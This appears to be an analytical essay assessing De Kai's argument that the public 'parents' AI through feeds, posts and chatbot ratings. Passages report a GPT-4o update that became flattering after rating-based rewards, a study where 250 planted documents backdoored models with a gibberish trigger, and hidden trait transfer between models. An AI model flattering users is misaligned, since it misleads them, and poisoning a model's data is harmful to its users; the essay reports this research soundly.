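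Universities do more of this than his remark implies. The main American accrediting body for computing degrees expects programmes to teach students about their ethical responsibilities. It is less clear whether this teaching changes what they do later. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas from software work. Those who had first seen the profession's code of ethics made much the same choices as those who hadn't. A good course offers much more than a page of principles, but even engineers with excellent principles may have managers who press them to release a product quickly.

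De Kai told Beals that policymakers are "struggling", because most come from law or politics and even technical people find the pace of AI challenging. He also said that about 99 per cent of people are in "freeze mode", aware that something huge is coming but unable to think what to do about it. That number is a figure of speech. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 American states in 2025, so lawmakers were acting, however well they understood the subject.

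De Kai concluded that because decisions about AI affect everyone, they shouldn't rest with "a handful" of people or with processes that have conflicts of interest. In the preface, he asks society to "co-create meaningful guidelines" for the systems that choose what people see. Neither the podcast nor the preface explains how millions of people would write guidelines together, or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

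### Google's ethics council

De Kai had sat on the kind of small, company-appointed body that he warns against. In March 2019 Google named him to an eight-member outside council to advise it on problems such as facial recognition and fairness. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Google promised four meetings that year and a public report. The members included a philosopher, AI researchers and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

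Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove James over her views on immigrants, the environment and LGBTQ people. Another member resigned. On 4 April Google closed the council, before its first formal meeting. VentureBeat's *Google's ethics council barely lasted a week* noted that the council had not appeared to have any binding power.

Joanna Bryson, another member, thought something had been lost, and described her colleagues as people who cared enough about being right to change their minds (Bryson, 2019). Outside experts were more critical. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute said such boards need public accountability and real authority. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted boards to be able to refuse projects. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings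 a year could influence a company that develops products continuously.

In his 2019 interview, days before the council closed, De Kai was already calling it "wishful thinking" to hope to control technology as governments control uranium, and saying that the priority was "to alter human culture". So this experience probably didn't turn him away from company committees and towards changing culture. In the 2025 Secure Talk interview, the council comes up only in Beals's introduction, as a credential, and De Kai doesn't discuss what went wrong with it.

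De Kai was probably too quick to dismiss the uranium comparison. Anyone can copy a finished model once it leaks, but training a leading one takes enormous numbers of specialised chips that very few factories can make. That is why the US government chose to apply pressure through chips.

### Parent-teacher associations for AI

He proposes that the public organise. Gaston reports that he wants to hold technology companies accountable for how they train their systems, and to set up bodies like parent-teacher associations (PTAs) for AI. In the book he compares technology companies to schools and suggests that readers form chapters. The notes to the second part of his AI and You interview list company responsibilities as a topic but don't include his views on them.

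A hostile reviewer on LessWrong tested the offer by following the link the book gives to readers who want to get involved. Ten months after publication, it led to a sign-up page for De Kai's newsletter, where the reviewer found promotion for the book and articles on AI and culture but nothing about PTAs. Reletter's June 2026 listing, which describes the newsletter as free previews of the paperback, is consistent with that. De Kai doesn't appear to have replied in public. The lack of a page about PTAs suggests that nobody had yet organised them, though it doesn't refute the idea.

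A real PTA has advantages that an AI version would lack. Parents know which school their child attends, can meet the head teacher, and in much of the United States can vote out the school board. Chatbot users are strangers to one another, and a company can ignore most of them without losing money. The groups that got their way at Google in 2019 and at OpenAI in 2023 were employees, whom a company can't easily replace.

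Users do sometimes get companies to reverse course, though. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after people complained that it had become absurdly flattering. That August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people missed it. The second episode should worry anyone hoping for an AI PTA, because some of those customers were attached to the model's warmth, and an organised public could demand worse behaviour as easily as better.

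### Did technology chiefs ask for regulation?

Public pressure matters less if the companies already want rules. In the book, De Kai writes that the heads of big tech companies "have actually begged for regulation", naming Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Amazon's Jeff Bezos. The LessWrong reviewer objects that he gives no source. The reviewer points out that Bezos has offered to help President Trump cut regulation, and that Zuckerberg signed an open letter calling for European data rules that would make it easier for Meta to train AI on its users' posts.

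De Kai's claim that tech companies "begged" for regulation has more support than the review allows, at least for 2019. That March, Zuckerberg published an article in the Washington Post asking governments for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. In September, Bezos told reporters that facial recognition needed regulation and that Amazon was drafting rules to offer to lawmakers. By the time the book came out, however, the claim badly needed a date. The word "begged" also puts the companies in too good a light, since they were offering to help write the rules.

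Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado, who has proposed a federal commission to oversee digital platforms, sensibly said on the podcast Technically Optimistic that Zuckerberg's wish for regulation was "of no interest to me, one way or another". He wanted the American people to be able to negotiate with the largest companies. De Kai wants roughly the same from a PTA, though Bennet would have a government agency support the public.

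De Kai is less hopeful about law. At Georgetown he said that guardrails and regulation alone would not be enough, and he wrote in the book's epilogue that "no amount of legal code can compensate for improper parenting". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law covers the values a company trains into its models or what a feed hides from its users, the two things De Kai most wants companies to answer for. The European Union's AI Act comes a little closer by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material.

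## What he told live audiences about parenting AI through everyday use

De Kai doesn't expect laws to fix what AI learns from people, so he asks people to behave differently. He made that case on 15 October 2025 in Gaston Hall at Georgetown University, before more than 200 people, including over 30 high-school students who came with their law and government teacher. Katy Bohinc, a Georgetown graduate who edited *Raising AI*, suggested the visit. De Kai also sat on a panel with Laura DeNardis, who directs the university's Center for Digital Ethics, and Edward Maloney, who runs its centre for teaching and learning. The Center for Digital Ethics billed both as respondents, but Georgetown University's story quotes neither.

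His San Francisco events add little to this. The Commonwealth Club billed its July talk as in-person only but also released it as a podcast episode. The episode's listing on LanguaTalk, a language-learning site, repeats the blurb from the ticket page and has no transcript. No recording of San Francisco Public Library's *De Kai in conversation with Ina Fried* (2025) appears to be public. He was still giving the same message in May 2026, when publicity for KALW's public radio event *The Bay Agenda* (2026) described AI as "something we're actively raising together".

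### "We are the training data"

At Georgetown, De Kai said that AIs, unlike toasters or steam engines, are part of society. A toaster works the same way however its owner behaves, but an AI system is trained partly on records of what people have said and done. De Kai concluded that people are its role models whether or not they mean to be. He told the audience, "We are the training data," and said that nothing he does with regulators or technology companies changes this.

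He then said that anyone in the room who worked on machine learning would understand that "there's only a few things we really control", and that training data is one of them. "We" now means engineers, who control training data because they decide which text to collect, what to throw out and how much weight to give the rest. The public produces much of that data but makes none of those decisions. Engineers also choose the score that a system learns to raise. A feed built to hold attention and a feed built to leave people satisfied could learn quite different things from the same clicks.

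In advice from the book quoted in the university's story, he encourages people to click more on stories that take a contrasting perspective or explain another culture, and to like and share respectful, fact-based discussions instead of insults and trolling. According to the notes to Team Human, how people behave in front of AIs matters more than what they tell the AIs.

Whether this works depends on how a person's behaviour reaches an AI system. A click can change that person's feed. A public post can end up in the text used to train a language model, and a company can use chats and ratings to train the next version of its chatbot.

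### Clicks and feeds

People have the most influence over their own feeds. In *AutoLike* (2025), Le, Elmalaki and colleagues built a program that interacts with TikTok videos, for example by liking them, and learns from what TikTok shows it next. In eight experiments, they used it to push the feed towards particular topics and sentiments.

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, tried something similar with about 2,000 frequent YouTube users. For a month, software played videos from balanced news channels in the background. YouTube then recommended more news, and people watched more of it. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that, compared with a control group, news rose by 12 percentage points as a share of the feed and by 16 points as a share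 of what people watched.

But encouraging the users themselves to watch news had no measurable effect. De Kai's advice is also encouragement, so people may not follow it, even though the clicks he recommends would work.

Feedback buttons change recommendations less reliably than clicks do. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), one woman said that after finishing a long video she had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. This fits the line in the Team Human notes, since the app gave more weight to what she did than to what she told it. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied nearly 23,000 YouTube users in 2022 and found that "Not interested" prevented only 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations. When Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick tested the same button with automated accounts, it removed 88 per cent of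 unwanted recommendations from the home page. The button may have worked better for these accounts because, unlike people, they never went back to watching what they had just rejected.

YouTube decides how much each of these signals counts, but viewers' own tastes matter a great deal. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Watts and colleagues (2023) gave bots the viewing histories of real users, then had some of the bots follow YouTube's recommendations. Those bots ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had chosen. The researchers concluded that what people watch mostly reflects what they want, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. That supports De Kai's demand that users look at their own behaviour, but it weakens his claim that feeds are mainly to blame.

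A more varied feed may not change the person reading it. Yu's participants watched more news without becoming less polarised or better informed. The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* describes four experiments in which balanced or slanted recommendations had little effect on the political views of about 9,000 people. Contrasting views can even do harm. In 2018 Christopher Bail and colleagues reported that Republicans paid to follow a liberal Twitter account for a month became more conservative. De Kai's advice about insults has better support, because in Piccardi's experiment on X people felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer hostile posts about it.

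The Mindplex reviewer, whose review is favorable, extends the argument from a person's own feed to everyone else's. If an algorithm learns from one user's "like" that people enjoy a post, it will show that post to more people, so the reviewer now tries not to like posts that could do harm if they spread, even accurate ones.

That is true in principle, but YouTube's engineers wrote in 2016 that they took a fixed number of training examples from each user so that very active viewers wouldn't dominate. With over a billion users, each person supplied less than a billionth of the examples. A single vote can matter much more on a particular post, especially early on. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments on a news site one fake upvote each, and those comments ended up with ratings 25 per cent higher on average. Most of that increase came from other readers following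 the first vote. The Mindplex reviewer's caution therefore makes most sense for new posts that few people have seen.

### Public writing

People who post in public have very little say in whether a language model is trained on their posts. The website's owner can ask companies not to crawl the site, or can sell them access, as Reddit did with Google and OpenAI in 2024. The AI company then decides which pages to keep.

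Someone who writes 1,000 thoughtful words a day in public for ten years produces 3.65 million words. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on roughly 27 trillion words, so even if the company had kept everything this person wrote, they would have supplied about one word in every 7.4 million. Nearly 900,000 people would have to write as much to supply 12 per cent of the text, the size of the change that Yu's participants saw in their own feeds.

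A small share of the text can still have a large influence. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least three. An enlarged version of that collection made up about 4 per cent of the text available for GPT-3 but 22 per cent of its training mix. Because OpenAI had decided to count their votes, a few Reddit users upvoting a good article were helping to choose what the model was trained on. Their upvoting is very close to what De Kai means by parenting.

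Rare subjects are another exception. In October 2025 Anthropic and two British research institutes showed that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it met a particular phrase. The number needed hardly changed as the models and their training data grew. But the trick worked because the other documents gave the phrase no competing meaning. Adding 250 polite documents could not teach a model politeness when millions of others show people being rude.

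In large amounts, though, the character of the text does matter. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models on extra documents about AI systems behaving well, and the share of misaligned answers on their test fell from 45 to 9 per cent. That is good evidence for De Kai's belief that AI learns how to behave from the text it is trained on. However, the documents were synthetic, and the researchers decided how many to add. A developer can make such a change much faster than the public could by behaving better.

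### Chats and ratings

What people type into a chatbot changes the underlying model only if the company later trains on it. In 2025, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford read the privacy policies of six American chatbot makers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default.

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out of having their conversations used for training through a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", but it may still train on a conversation if they rate an answer in it with a thumbs up or down. Anthropic changed its terms in autumn 2025 and asked users of its consumer plans to choose whether it could train on their chats, with the switch set to yes by default. Both companies exclude business customers' data by default. These settings complicate De Kai's idea of duty, because people who opt out to protect their privacy also give up this way of influencing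 AI.

Ratings can change a model quickly, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. By its account, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some of its testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but trial users seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

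No single rating could have done this. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and if just one in a hundred had rated a single answer that week, each rating would have been one of 5 million. Together, users had unintentionally taught the model to flatter them, much as De Kai warns. But OpenAI had chosen to reward the model for good ratings and to overrule its testers. It withdrew the update within days.

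Each paid rater has far more influence. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors who wrote example answers and ranked the system's own answers. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, even when the InstructGPT model was more than a hundred times smaller.

### Who the parents are

*Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* welcomes the idea of raising AI but argues that De Kai has picked the wrong parents. Children copy classmates and neighbours too, but that doesn't make those people their parents. A parent takes responsibility for a child, controls its early surroundings and shapes its values before it goes out into the world, and users do none of this. The reviewer instead casts the engineers who train a model as its early parents and the companies that deploy it as its later ones. Research scientists are more like evolution,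 since they determine what kinds of mind are possible, and users are the community the child moves through. In reply to a comment on the post, the reviewer adds that the danger comes from inside, because builders are still making decisions about design, data and deployment.

The review also compares De Kai to an absentee parent who blames the environment for how his child turned out. The comparison is unfair because he told the Georgetown audience that he still works with regulators and technology companies. But he does expect a lot from people who have much less power than his colleagues.

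De Kai's best answer is that children can take after people who have no authority over them. In the preface, he calls users "parental guardians and role models", and a role model doesn't have to control anything. One careless parent wouldn't bring down society, but on Strike Graph's podcast he said it would "fall apart in one generation" if every parent in the world decided overnight that it didn't matter how they brought up their children.

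He also chose the word "parent" for a practical reason. The South China Morning Post quotes the book as saying that having children makes people want to become better versions of themselves more than anything else does. People will probably not feel the same about a video feed.

The preface ends with "It takes a village". In the proverb, the villagers help to raise a child who already has parents, so the line supports the reviewer's case more than De Kai may have intended.

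De Kai has the stronger case on individual influence over feeds, because users can train what they themselves see. The reviewer calls this "harm reduction" instead of parenthood, and is right that it barely changes the system for anyone else. On public writing, the reviewer is right about individuals and about who makes the decisions, but De Kai is right that the public's combined output matters enormously. The flattery episode supports both of them, because users supplied the bad influence and the company was responsible for letting it in.

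Chirag Shah, whose own *Raising AI* came out in 2026, uses parenthood to describe a method of supervision. Parents set strict rules for a small child, explain and negotiate as it grows, and eventually treat it as a partner. Shah wants people to give AI autonomy in the same stages. On this view, developers and regulators would do most of the parenting, since they can withhold autonomy from a whole model. Users would also have a parental job, more definite than liking polite posts, whenever they decide whether an AI agent may send an email or spend money without asking.

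### The last generation

"We are the last generation of humans that gets to parent AIs," De Kai said at Georgetown, arguing that AIs in the labs will do most of the parenting from now on. He made the same claim on *AI and You*, and the notes to *The AI Download* call this generation "our last chance to get it right".

The change he describes was already well under way by then. In 2024 Nvidia reported that AI had generated over 98 per cent of the data it used to teach its Nemotron-4 model how to answer people. That year Microsoft trained Phi-4 on data that was 40 per cent synthetic. Anthropic had been using AI to judge AI answers against written principles since 2022. By January 2026 it was also using Claude to write practice conversations based on Claude's constitution and to rank possible replies.

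AI teachers can also pass on habits that nobody notices. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned them. After training on those lists, a second model named the owl as its favourite animal far more often. This happened only when both models started from the same base model, or a closely matched one. If a bad habit can spread the same way, De Kai has good reason to worry about how the early models turn out.

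People still make the most important choices. They write the principles that AI judges apply, decide which model will teach the next one, and choose the tests it has to pass. Nvidia started with about 20,000 human-labelled examples. Human writing is also still useful. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get worse, and other researchers found that keeping the original human data in the mix prevents much of the damage.

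De Kai's phrase at Georgetown, "one last shot", is also too strong. A company can rewrite its principles and train again, as long as people keep control of the process. Feeds will also keep learning from their users, because the only way to find out what someone wants to watch is to observe what they do.

The prediction also weakens his case for treating users as the parents. If AIs in the labs will raise the next generation, the developers who choose the AI teachers and write their instructions will have the most say. The LessWrong reviewer had already named developers as the parents.
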